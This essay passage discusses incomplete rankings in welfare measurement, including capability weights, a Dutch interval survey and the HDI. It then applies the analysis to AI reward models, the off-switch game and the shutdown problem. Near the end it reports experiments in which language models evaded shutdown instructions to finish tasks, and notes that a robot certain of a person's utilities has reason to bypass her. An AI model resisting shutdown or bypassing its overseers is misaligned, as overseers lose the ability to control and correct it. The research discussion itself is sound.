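Dushnik and Miller proved that every partial ordering contains exactly the comparisons shared by some set of complete orders. They call the smallest number of orders needed the partial ordering's dimension. Two orders are enough here. A weight of 0.4 gives B, E, A, D, C, and a weight of 0.7 gives A, D, E, B, C. These orders agree only on the five settled comparisons, so publishing both would preserve the partial ranking.

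The official could also publish the range of places each programme can take. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) does something similar for people born in different decades, varying a parameter on which ethical views differ. The 1940s cohort always has the highest social welfare and the 1980s cohort the lowest, but the order of the cohorts in between depends on the parameter. The method compares groups in pairs, which can make the ranges slightly too wide. In the official's case, pairwise comparison allows E any place from first to fourth, because no programme ranks above it at every weight. Checking each weight shows that E only comes second, third or fourth.

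Another approach is to report an upper and a lower limit for each score. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, describe this for people whose preferences are incomplete. They measure a person's well-being by the income that, together with normal health, she would find as good as her present life. If her preferences are incomplete, she can only say that this income lies between two figures. She counts as better off than someone else if her lower figure is above the other person's upper figure.

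That standard is too strict for the official's programmes. A scores between 5.6 and 6.8, and D between 4.2 and 6.6. These ranges overlap, but A is better than D at every weight, and the official can use the same weight for both. Comparing separate limits makes more sense between two people, since they may not share a weight.

The completed list also narrows the choices the official can defend. Under the partial ranking, the official could fund either A or B and let cost or a residents' vote decide. With a fixed weight of 0.55, funding A looks like a mistake, although the official's reasons haven't changed.

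The value judgement is also harder to see. A council that receives the scores 6.35 and 6.2 may take the difference for a measurement, when it mostly reflects the decision to count a point of health as 1.22 points of schooling. The person who sets the weight may even have chosen it for its result. For example, an official with a friend at the clinic could announce a weight of 0.6 and never mention A. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) provides a method for finding the weights that give a country its best possible place in the OECD's Better Life Index, and suggests that universities could use it on their own rankings. The method is useful for exploring a ranking, but an institution could just as easily use it to find weights that favour itself.

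### The case for completing

The need to decide by a deadline is by itself a weak reason to complete a ranking, because the official can pick a maximal option without ranking everything. If there were money for three programmes, the official could still use the partial ranking. It rules out any selection that includes C, or that includes D without A, and leaves three acceptable selections.

Consistency is a better reason to fix a weight. Suppose a hundred local officers each choose between A and B for similar districts. If each may use any weight from 0.4 to 0.7, some districts will get a clinic and others a school, though no difference between the districts explains it. If all the officers use the same weight, they treat like cases alike. A fixed weight also prevents the loss from two choices that imply different weights, and no one has to keep a record of earlier decisions.

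A completion has this advantage only if it applies the same weight to every option. *Rank-optimal weighting* notes that countries lack a common yardstick for comparison when each has its own weights. The same objection applies to maximin. However, a common weight overrides individual priorities. With a common weight of 0.55, Maria counts as better off with B than with A, although she prefers A.

Policymakers also want a single figure. Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, cites a 2009 commission, named partly after Sen, which acknowledged "strong demands to develop a single scalar measure" of the quality of life. She compares weights on capabilities with the prices that statisticians use to calculate gross domestic product. Childcare at home has no price, and prices can leave out environmental damage, yet statisticians revise the measure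 instead of abandoning it. Alkire suggests that governments could set and revise capability weights in the same imperfect way. The comparison supports using a provisional weight, though Sen, whom she quotes, requires agreement only on weights "or at least on a range of weights".

Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, thinks that Sen's deliberate vagueness about weights may have left the capability approach open to attacks on the weights in its best-known applications. But those applications already had fixed weights, and critics asked what justified them, which choosing a number doesn't answer.

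A published weight gives people something definite to dispute. If the official announces only a range and then funds B, residents who wanted A can't tell which judgement went against them. If the official announces 0.55 before anyone has scored the programmes, nobody can say the weight was picked to suit the result. Once the scores are in, the official can add that A would come first at any weight above 4/7. A resident who thinks a point of health is worth one and a half points of schooling, a weight of 0.6, then knows that persuading the official would change the decision.

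## What completion changes in measured results

Raising the weight on health from 0.55 to 0.6 moves the official's money from B to A. Economists have measured how much such choices matter for real people and countries, and their studies deal with two separate problems. First, people may disagree. Maria and Tom each have an exact weight, but the weights differ, so a single ranking has to overrule at least one of them. Second, one person may have no exact weight. Suppose a third resident, Ines, lives with A and accepts any weight on health from 0.4 to 0.7. Nobody is overruling her, but her preferences don't give an exact level of well-being.

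### Measuring a life by an interval

Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, studied the second problem with a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults. They measured well-being by equivalent income, as Decancq did in earlier work with Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, but used perfect health and perfect social relations as the standard instead of normal health. Someone with €1,800 a month and poor health who would be just as content with €1,200 a month, perfect health and perfect social relations has an equivalent income of €1,200.

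If a person's preferences are incomplete, her equivalent income is an interval, and its width measures how incomplete they are around her present life. For Ines, we can use balanced lives instead of incomes. At every weight she accepts, A is better than any balanced life below (5.6, 5.6) and worse than any above (6.8, 6.8), so her interval runs from 5.6 to 6.8.

The survey finds each interval by repeated halving. It starts with a lower bound of zero and an upper bound equal to the respondent's income. Someone with €1,800 first compares her present life with an imaginary life that has €900 and perfect health and social relations. If she prefers the imaginary life, the upper bound falls to €900 and the next offer is €450. If she then prefers her present life, the lower bound rises to €450 and the next offer is €675. The questions stop when the interval is no wider than €1, when she answers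 "Don't know", or after ten rounds. If she answers "Don't know" at €675, her interval stays at €450 to €900.

Twenty-six percent of respondents answered "Don't know" at some point, most of them within the first four rounds. The other respondents' intervals shrank to a few euros.

Burone and Decancq argue that "Don't know" answers mostly reflect real difficulty in comparing lives. Respondents took longer on questions they answered this way. People in worse health, for whom perfect health is a more distant prospect, gave the answer more often, as did people who said the questions had made them think.

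But people who found the questions unclear were also more likely to answer "Don't know", and conscientious people were slightly less likely to. This pattern fits carelessness or confusion better than deep reflection. The survey also asked which life respondents would choose "without a doubt", so someone with a mild preference could honestly have answered "Don't know". The 26% is therefore better read as the share of people who were unsure than as the share whose values have gaps.

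### The Hurwicz rule

To rank people by well-being, a government needs one number for each interval. Burone and Decancq propose four axioms for choosing it:

- Bound invariance: two people with the same interval have the same well-being.
- Monotonicity in bounds: if one person's lower and upper bounds are both at least as high as another's, so is her well-being.
- α-balanced invariance: for some number α between 0 and 1, well-being stays the same when the lower bound falls and the upper bound rises, provided that the fall times (1 − α) equals the rise times α.
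- Normalization: if the interval is a single income, well-being equals that income.

Together, the axioms imply that well-being equals (1 − α) times the lower bound plus α times the upper bound. The first axiom implies that only the two bounds matter. The third implies that any interval has the same well-being as the single income given by this formula, because the weighted changes in the two bounds cancel out. The fourth then implies that the person's well-being equals that income. The rule is named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed a similar one in 1951 for decisions under ignorance.

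Ines's well-being is 5.6 + 1.2α. Her neighbour Paul lives with E, which is worth 6 at any weight, so she counts as worse off than Paul if α is below 1/3 and better off if it is above 1/3. If the official applies the rule to the lowest and highest scores of each of the five programmes, E ranks first when α is below 1/9, B ranks first when α is between 1/9 and 1, and A and B tie for first when α = 1.

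Without the third axiom, the other three don't single out the Hurwicz rule, because the geometric mean of the two bounds also satisfies them. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that the third axiom makes the rule linear and fixes one α for everybody, and they defend it as the simplest way to make a hidden choice visible. Their broader point, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that any method that turns intervals into a complete ranking has to set how much the upper part of an interval counts.

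### Who counts as worst off

The choice of α matters most to governments that give priority to the people at the bottom. This table describes the tenth of respondents with the lowest well-being at each α and gives the Gini coefficient of well-being for the whole sample. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 100, when one person has everything.

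| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income of the bottom tenth | €1,606 | €1,237 | €1,111 | €1,097 | €1,075 |
| Share of the bottom tenth who answered "Don't know" | 65% | 46% | 32% | 27% | 20% |
| Share of the bottom tenth who are pensioners | 28% | 16% | 13% | 13% | 14% |
| Gini coefficient, whole sample | 39.8 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 34.6 |

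In practice, using the lower bound (α = 0) favours the people with the widest intervals, though it looks cautious because it gives priority to anyone who might be badly off. The people it favours have an average income not far below the sample's average of about €1,800, and most of them are in the bottom tenth because they answered "Don't know". Most of the change comes between α = 0 and α = 0.5, and an official who had already rejected the lower bound would get similar results from any α between 0.5 and 1.

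Only 42% of the people in the bottom tenth under the lower bound are still there under the upper bound (one passage gives 45%). About 11% of the original group move to the top tenth. Everyone who replaces those who leave comes from the second-lowest tenth, so nobody who looked comfortable under the lower bound falls into the bottom tenth under the upper bound.

Such large changes in the bottom tenth are surprising, because few comparisons between people are in doubt. Burone and Decancq count one person as better off than another if she is ahead at every α applied to both. This ranks 89% of pairs. The order of the other 11% depends on α, and some of those pairs include a person whose interval has a very low lower bound, which puts her in the bottom tenth at α = 0.

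The elicitation method adds to this effect. About 5% of respondents answered "Don't know" to the first question, which gave them an interval from zero to their full income. At α = 0 their well-being is zero, and they make up about half of the bottom tenth. At α = 1 their well-being equals their full income, as if their health and social relations were already perfect. Few of them can be unable to say whether their present life is better than having almost no income. A few more questions after the first "Don't know" would probably narrow these intervals and keep more of the same people in the bottom tenth at both extremes. Burone and Decancq accept that the measured intervals may be wider than the true ones, but they don't estimate how much of the reshuffling this explains.

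The main results hold up in other checks. Without the weights that correct for who took part, 68% of the bottom tenth at α = 0 answered "Don't know", and the Gini coefficients at the two extremes differ by 5.4 points. Adding back 136 people excluded for rushing raises those figures to 72% and 6.2 points. In the main sample, the gap is nine to ten points when measured with versions of the Gini coefficient that give more weight to the bottom. The check on who answers "Don't know" is less useful, because the table for the unweighted sample has exactly the same coefficients as the weighted one.

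Burone and Decancq also warn that people might exaggerate their uncertainty to get priority, and that the first offer, at half of a person's income, may pull later answers towards it. For policy, they suggest helping people who are in the bottom group at both extremes of α, or at every α in a narrower range such as 0.25 to 0.5. The bottom tenth of their sample contains 205 people, and 87 people are in it at both extremes. A government with money to help 205 people would still need another way to choose the other 118.

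### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990, and it is the best-known official completion of a ranking based on capabilities. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), it covers life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* gives the current scales, on which each country gets a score between 0 and 1 for each of the three:

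- Health is life expectancy minus 20, divided by 65.
- Education is the average of two fractions: the years of schooling a child can expect, divided by 18, and the average years that adults have had, divided by 15.
- Income is ln(income / 100) divided by ln(750), which is 0 at $100 a year and 1 at $75,000.

The index is the geometric mean of the three scores, the cube root of their product. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic mean, so a gain in one score always made up for an equal loss in another.

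In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*, Kuwait has higher life expectancy (80.4 years to 77.2) and higher income ($56,612 to $34,507) than Türkiye, while Türkiye is ahead on both measures of schooling. Dominance leaves the two countries unranked, so their order depends on the index formula, which puts Türkiye one place higher.

| Country | Health | Education | Income | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
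|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.854 |
| Kuwait | 0.929 | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.852 | 0.861 |

With the old arithmetic mean and the same scores, Kuwait would be ahead. The geometric mean favours Türkiye because its scores are more even.

The weights matter as much as the kind of mean. *A robust interpretation of criteria interactions* (Mayag, 2024) shows that the HDI formula is equivalent to an additive model, so shifting the weights has much the same effect as it did for the official's programmes. If education's weight fell from a third to below 32.5%, with health and income sharing the rest equally, Kuwait would overtake Türkiye.

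### What an extra year of life is worth

Any index that combines income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, namely the extra income that would make up for losing one. Under the current formula, an extra year raises the health score by a proportion of 1/(life expectancy − 20), and an extra dollar raises the income score by a proportion of 1/(income × ln(income/100)). Dividing the first by the second gives the price:

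income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

Under the geometric mean, a year of life is worth about $58 in a country with an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60, and about $5,180 in a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80. An arithmetic mean with the same scales would value a year at about 10% of income everywhere, which is $102 in the poor country and $5,090 in the rich one. The geometric mean therefore nearly halves the value of a year in the poor country and hardly changes it in the rich one.

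The economist Martin Ravallion did this calculation for the formula introduced in 2010. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he found that it valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's income was only 460 times the poorest's. Zimbabwe's HDI would rise if it adopted a policy that raised annual income by $0.52 a head and shortened lives by a year. Ravallion also found that the switch to the geometric mean had lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. By contrast, he reports in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

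Francisco Rodriguez defended the index for UNDP. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion describes him as arguing that such trade-offs are irrelevant to the HDI and that even calculating them is incorrect. Ravallion replies that Rodriguez also criticizes the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion's argument is stronger. UNDP may never have meant to price a year of life, but ranking Türkiye above Kuwait requires a judgment about how much schooling makes up for a shorter life and a lower income.

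Ravallion had proposed replacing the HDI with an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which adds up the three scores after raising each to a power between 0 and 1. A later reply that is harder to answer, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, accepts that Chakravarty's index has more sensible trade-offs but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. The article traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. This suggests that checking only an index's trade-offs, or only its rankings, can miss a serious fault.

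Ravallion's figure for Zimbabwe also raises a problem beyond where to set a weight within a reasonable range. If every reasonable person valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at $20 or more, an index that valued it at $0.51 would reverse some comparisons on which they all agreed, so it would not be a faithful completion.

### How many country rankings survive

Foster and colleagues tested the old arithmetic version on 2004 data for 177 countries. In 69.7% of pairs, the higher-ranked country dominated the other, so their order was the same under any weights. The order of the other 30%, roughly 4,700 pairs, depended on the equal weights. Most of those rankings were still fairly stable. About 92% of all pairs had a robustness of at least 25%, compared with 14% for B's lead over A.

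The top of the table was much less secure. Only four of the 45 pairs among the ten leading countries kept their order at every weight. The size of a lead was also a poor guide to its robustness. Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada by the same 0.006, but Australia's lead held at every weight and Ireland's had a robustness of 14%. Iceland's lead over the United States was twice as large, but its robustness was only 28%. The order depends most on the weights in the top ten, which newspapers report more than any other part of the ranking.

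Measured changes over time can also depend on the choice of weights. Seth and McGillivray reported in 2016 that more than two-thirds of countries' HDI improvements between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to the alternative weights they selected.

Cherchye, Ooghe and Van Puyenbroeck (2005), in *Robust human development rankings*, allow for disagreement about the scales and the kind of mean as well as the weights. They divide each country's figure for a component by a benchmark, such as the median country's figure, and let experts disagree about the benchmark within a set range. A lower benchmark makes each point of that component count for more, so disagreement about benchmarks replaces disagreement about weights. They consider every index that rises with each score and never falls when the same total is spread more evenly.

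One country is ahead of another on all of these indices if its lowest score, the sum of its two lowest scores and the sum of all three are each at least as high as the other's, and at least one of them is higher. On UNDP's own scales, Türkiye leads Kuwait on the lowest score (0.800 to 0.695) and the sum of the two lowest (1.680 to 1.624), but Kuwait leads on the sum of all three (2.582 to 2.563), so the two countries are unranked even if everyone accepts the benchmarks.

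Cherchye and colleagues offer two ways to combine the benchmarks. Under strong dominance, a country must do at least as well as another under every agreed benchmark. Under weak dominance, it must do better under at least one and worse under none. Weak dominance ranks more pairs of countries, but a ranking can then depend on a few benchmarks when the rest leave the pair unranked.

More recent work has tried other rules. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* compares the 2020 index with a Condorcet ranking, which treats the components as voters and ignores the size of each lead. Under that rule, Kuwait would beat Türkiye by two components to one. The rule avoids putting a monetary value on a year of life, but it lets tiny leads on two components outweigh a huge lead on the third. In *Measuring human development*, Pinar, Stengos and Topaloglou looked for the weights that give the most favourable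 picture of world development and found that they put considerably more on education than on income or life expectancy. Because those weights were chosen to make the picture look as good as possible, they give no reason to think that education matters most.

### Telling the two sources apart

The Dutch results changed with α because individual respondents had intervals rather than single values. The survey used each person's own preferences between income, health and social relations, so it didn't require agreement on a common weight. The choice of perfect health and social relations as the reference life is still open to dispute. Another reference could change the order of people whose preferences are complete, much as Tom moved ahead of Maria when the official stopped asking about balanced lives.

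The HDI results changed because of disputed weights, scales and formulas. UNDP doesn't ask people which life they prefer when it builds the index, so the rankings can't show whether individuals have gaps in their preferences. A committee whose members each had an exact but different weight would leave Türkiye and Kuwait unranked, and so would a single person like Ines.

The two cases need different remedies. If people have exact but different weights, a government can hold a vote on a common one or, as the Dutch survey did, judge each person's life by their own preferences. Neither works for Ines, who has no exact weight. A vote might impose 0.55 on her, but that would be no closer to her view than 0.45. Better questions would help if her incompleteness is tentative. If it is assertive, someone still has to choose α or leave her unranked against Paul.

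Rankings can also be wrong because of errors in the data. Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer, in *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error*, estimate that up to 34% of countries are in the wrong development category because of updated data, revised formulas and the thresholds between categories. Türkiye's lead over Kuwait is only 0.001, so a small correction to either country's schooling figures could reverse it even if everyone accepted the weights.

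## Giving an AI system an objective based on an incomplete ranking

An official can leave two programmes unranked and explain to residents which comparisons are settled and which are not. If the district wants an AI system to advise residents or choose programmes, somebody has to put the ranking into a form the system can use. The most common training methods need a single number for each outcome, and assigning those numbers completes the ranking that the official was trying to leave incomplete.

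### Assistance without a single scale

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, built a formal model of AI assistance on Sen's and Nussbaum's work. In the model, a person's freedom is the set of lives she could achieve, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her. Her values give each life a list of scores, one for each of her life goals, and one life is better than another only if its scores dominate the other's. Sen's own formula gave each life a single number. London and Heidari dropped this partly to make room for people who think that some things, such as a person's dignity, can't be traded off against others.

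Their model also sets a minimum level for each of the ten basic capabilities on Nussbaum's list, which include life, bodily health and affiliation. The minimum can vary with a person's characteristics, such as a severe disability, but not with her wealth or her society.

Suppose the five programmes stand for five lives open to a resident called Rosa, whose goals are health and schooling, with minimums of 5 and 3. Her maximal lives are A (8, 4), B (5, 8), D (9, 1) and E (6, 6). D is maximal because London and Heidari use no weights, and the official needed weights to rank A above D. Only A, B and E meet both minimums.

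London and Heidari give two necessary conditions for an AI system's interaction with Rosa to be permissible:

- She must still have at least one life that meets every minimum.
- For each of her maximal lives, she must still have some life that is at least as good on every goal.

An assistant that left Rosa only A would meet the minimums condition but break the other condition, because A is no substitute for B, D or E. The assistant may replace A with A+ or remove C, but it may not remove D, even though D falls below the minimum for schooling. London and Heidari accept that someone may choose a life below a minimum, as long as she was free to do otherwise.

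Permissible assistance may still be trivial. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives its owner a new option but does not advance most people's life plans. London and Heidari call a benefit meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities or advances her life plans. To advance her plans, an interaction must preserve or match every maximal life and add a life that is better than one of them. A+ would qualify. A new life scoring (7, 5) would not, because it is unranked against A, B, D and E. In their verbal explanation of the definition, however, London and Heidari count any new way of pursuing a life plan. This version seems closer to the point of the capability approach, since Rosa might well choose (7, 5).

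An assistant may override what someone wants at the moment only when it knows what she would choose if she were well informed, she is missing some fact, there is no way to tell her in time, and intervening does her no more harm than it prevents. London and Heidari's example is a friend who pulls a distracted passenger off the wrong train. These conditions rule out steering Rosa from A to B for her own good if her values don't rank the two lives, because there is then no fact about which one she would choose if she knew more.

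The user therefore still chooses among the maximal lives. The model also leaves out how values change and whose interests come first when a system affects several people. London and Heidari say that they don't currently intend anyone to automate it. They offer it as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and it works as a set of limits on what an assistant may do. The model gives no guidance on whether to spend a limited budget on improving A or on improving B.

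In *A Model for the Capability Approach*, a short and preliminary paper, Parikh (2025) asks whether a town should build a swimming pool or run a bus line, and argues that it needs a measure of how much each adds to people's capabilities. In his model, each person has one value for each state of the world, and her capabilities are worth as much as the best state they let her reach. Her gain from a bus line is then the value of the best state she can reach with it minus the value of the best state she can reach without it. But the model assumes that a best state exists. If Rosa can reach A and B, and the two can't be ranked, the town can't do the subtraction until someone chooses a weight for comparing them. Parikh also points out that one person's new capability can harm another, as when someone buys a gun and threatens the seller, so a town would also need to compare one person's gains with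 another's losses.

### How training data force a completion

Developers of language models usually obtain the single number from people's choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe the procedure in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator has to pick one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

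Training a reward model on an annotator's comparisons completes the ranking at two points. The annotator has to rank pairs that she may be unable to rank, and the reward model then places all answers on one scale, which ranks even pairs that nobody has compared. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to preference models more generally because they usually give each person a complete ordering that ignores context.

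Suppose Ines, who accepts any weight on health from 0.4 to 0.7, is an annotator choosing between the official's programmes. Benavoli and colleagues assume that someone in her position settles on a weight for each question, and that this weight varies between questions. Suppose her weight averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it is almost always within her range. She picks A over B only when her weight is above 4/7, which happens about 33% of the time. She picks A+ over B about 56% of the time and always picks A+ over A.

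Benavoli and colleagues give a general formula for these frequencies. The chance that she picks x over y is approximately

Φ( (x's lead at her average weight) / (τ × |x's lead in health − x's lead in schooling|) )

where τ is the standard deviation of her weight and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For A against B, the lead is −0.15 and the denominator is 0.05 × 7, or 0.35, so the chance is Φ(−0.43), about 33%.

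The formula has the same form as a standard model of human error, in which a person has one utility function but sometimes misjudges options that are close in value. Ines picks A on some days and B on others, and each choice agrees with a weight she accepts. A learner that assumes the error model will infer from this variation that she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who have to choose between incomparable options will look less rational to the learner than they are.

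A reward model with one constant level of error can't fit her answers. If it matches the 33% and the 56%, it predicts that she would pick A+ over A only 72% of the time, but she always does. This is a statistical form of the small-improvement test. Another check would be to offer her B against a copy of B with both scores lowered by 0.15. At her average weight, B leads this copy by 0.15, the same as its lead over A. A careless annotator with a constant level of error would pick the copy a third of the time, while Ines would never pick it, because B is better at every weight. So ordinary forced choices can reveal gaps, but only if the learner allows the apparent error to differ between pairs.

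Pooling the answers of many annotators hides even this. If a third of them share Maria's weight of 0.7 and the rest share Tom's 0.4, A also beats B a third of the time, although each annotator always gives the same answer. Developers could tell the cases apart by asking the same person the same question more than once.

Edelman and colleagues add that an ordering doesn't record why someone prefers one thing to another. A choice looks the same in the data whether it comes from a considered value, social pressure or an addiction. They propose models that represent values together with the reasons behind them, and acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Allowing annotators to leave pairs unranked wouldn't meet their objection, because a partial ordering doesn't include reasons either.

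### When an assistant should ask

The appearance of irrationality matters most when an AI system can decide whether to consult people. Benavoli and colleagues study this with a version of the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot aims only to satisfy a human's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices. It proposes a change and can make it at once, do nothing, or let her decide.

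Suppose the district has A and the robot proposes B. If the robot is certain that the weight is 0.55, it values B at 6.35 and A at 6.2. If it lets Ines decide, she will keep A a third of the time, which gives an expected score of 6.30, so by its own calculation the robot does better without asking her. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result that a robot certain of a person's utilities never does best by deferring to her if her choices look noisy. Forcing Ines to choose therefore gives the robot a reason to bypass her.

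A robot that is uncertain about the person's weight can again have a reason to ask her. If it thinks the weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, B has an expected score of 6.35 and A has 6.2. A person who knows her own weight would pick B in one case and A in the other, and get 6.8 either way. If she sometimes errs, the robot has to weigh the value of her knowledge against how often she errs. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did.

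### Letting annotators leave a pair unranked

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting annotators return more than one option. Ines would return both options when offered A and B, but only A when offered A and D. The learner then fits several utility functions instead of one. In a simulated example, it recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such answers about 60 options. It recovered only the order each function gives the options, so developers can't add or average the recovered numbers as if they were the official's scores. To learn how someone ranks gambles, the learner would have to see her choose between gambles.

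A learner with too few utility functions can also make wrong predictions. In the simulated example, the person keeps every option that is best on at least one function. Suppose the learner has only two functions, the scores at weights of 0.4 and 0.7. F, which scores 6.4 on both health and schooling, is best at neither weight when A and B are available, so the learner would expect Ines to reject it. But F is best at weights between 0.54 and 0.59, so she would keep it under Levi's rule. Adding a third function at 0.57 would correct the prediction.

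For the off-switch game, Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is rational and may leave options unranked, deferring to her is never worse than acting or doing nothing. They present this as a recovery of the earlier result, but it is weaker when the options are unranked. In their model, a person keeps what she has unless the proposal is better, so Ines would keep A. Deferring gives (8, 4) and acting at once gives (5, 8). Neither is better than the other, so the robot has no reason either to ask or to avoid asking. Benavoli and colleagues write that the robot stays undecided in such cases and takes no action, but the ranking doesn't rule out acting. The designer has to add a rule that the person decides whenever the options are unranked. London and Heidari's conditions would also leave the choice to her.

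They also state that if the person's choices are noisy and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is always worse than one of the alternatives. This holds where one option dominates the other, a restriction they mention when they compare their results, but it can fail when neither dominates. For example, if Ines were equally likely to pick A or B, deferring would give expected scores of (6.5, 6), which neither A nor B dominates.

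Their proofs assume one human, a robot whose only objective is to satisfy her preferences, and learning by Bayes's rule, the standard way to update probabilities. Under these assumptions, she gains nothing by lying to the robot. This would not hold in a district, where Maria could exaggerate her concern for health to pull the result towards A. Critics have argued that a robot and a person may disagree about facts as well as values, and Benavoli and colleagues accept that this undermines the guarantee. Critics also say that an AI system may lack the information to assign precise probabilities and should learn with sets of probabilities instead. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a system that learns with precise probabilities can still learn an incomplete ranking.

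They didn't test their proposal on human annotators. The closest evidence is the Dutch survey, where some of the "Don't know" answers probably reflected confusion. Annotators in a hurry might also press "cannot compare" out of confusion. A "tie" button couldn't replace "cannot compare" if developers counted ties as equality, because Ines would mark both A and A+ as tied with B, and the reward model would have to give A and A+ the same number.

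### One weighted sum or several policies

A designer who controls the rewards directly can keep health and schooling separate from the start. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) to raise the expected total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers. The designer can combine the list into a weighted sum before training, or train several policies and let someone choose between them.

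Suppose each of the five programmes is the result of a different policy. Training on a weighted sum finds the policy with the highest score at the chosen weight.

| Weight on health | Policy that training selects |
|---|---|
| Below 4/7 (0.57) | B |
| Between 4/7 and 3/4 | A |
| Above 3/4 | D |

E never gets the highest score, whatever weights the designer tries. As the official found, a fair coin toss between A and B matches E on expected schooling and does better on expected health, so it scores higher than E whenever health has any weight. The toss's score is the average of A's and B's, so at least one of them must also score higher than E. If health has no weight, B scores highest.

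Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants. Under Levi's rule, the official shouldn't fund E. But an assistant trained on weighted sums that offered Rosa only the winning options would remove E from her choices, and so break London and Heidari's condition that she keep a match for every maximal life. A developer who saw only A, B and D might also wrongly conclude that no policy can reach 6 on both scores.

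Other formulas can select E. One takes the highest available score on each goal, here 9 for health and 8 for schooling, and minimizes the largest shortfall from either. It selects E, which falls short by at most 3, compared with 4 for A and B, 5 for C and 7 for D. But the designer must also decide whether to apply the formula to average results or to each run separately. A fair coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (6.5, 6), so its largest shortfall on average results is 2.5, and it ranks above E. On each run, the coin toss falls short by 4, so E ranks higher. People who will live with one result would probably prefer to apply the formula to each run, while a ministry that funds hundreds of districts might prefer to apply it to averages.

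Training several policies avoids fixing a weight, but the designer still has to decide which policies to keep. The weights from 0.4 to 0.7 keep only A and B. Sen's rule adds E, and dominance alone adds D as well. With more goals and longer tasks, the list can become too long for anyone to read. A user who picks different policies on different occasions can also end up with a total that is worse on every goal than another available total, as the official did by making two choices that implied different weights.

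### What one reward can express

A single reward function ranks every pair of policies, because each policy has one expected total reward. It therefore can't represent the official's incomplete ranking, but it can be a faithful completion of it, for example with a weight of 0.55.

Some objectives don't even have a faithful completion of this kind. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the current situation and action cannot express some tasks and some orderings of policies. The official's wish to treat like districts alike is a simple example. Suppose a system funds a programme in one district and then in another, and the official wants A in both or B in both, but not one of each. For "A, A" to beat "A, B", the second decision must earn more for A than for B. For "B, B" to beat "B, A", it must earn more for B than for A. No such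 reward can do both unless the description of the situation at the second decision includes the system's first choice. Designers can often add this information if they notice that it is missing.

### Do language models have complete preferences?

Forced choice also affects attempts to measure trained models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a single utility function, with random variation, to the answers. Larger models gave more decisive and less circular answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues took the greater decisiveness as a sign that preferences become more complete as models grow.

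But decisive answers are weak evidence of completeness when the respondent has to pick one of two options. An annotator might, like Ines, accept any weight from 0.4 to 0.7 but always use 0.55 when she has to choose. Her answers would be perfectly decisive, with no cycles, and a single utility function would predict all of them, yet she would say that she can't rank A and B if that were an allowed answer. Indecisive answers are just as hard to interpret, because a model that picks A half the time might rank the options equally, have no ranking of them, or be responding to the wording of the question.

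Models trained on forced choices may also have learned to answer decisively. To test for gaps in a model's ranking, researchers would have to allow the answer "neither is better" and check whether the model still gives it after they slightly improve one option. Even a clear pattern in these answers would only be evidence about stated preferences. A model that says in conversation that neither option is better might still always pick the same one when it acts.

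### Gaps as a safety measure

Thornley wants to create gaps in the ranking on purpose, to solve what AI researchers call the shutdown problem. The problem is to build a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which leading language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around an instruction to shut down so that they could finish their tasks. They also report a theorem of Thornley's that explains why the problem is hard. A system that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it, and a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

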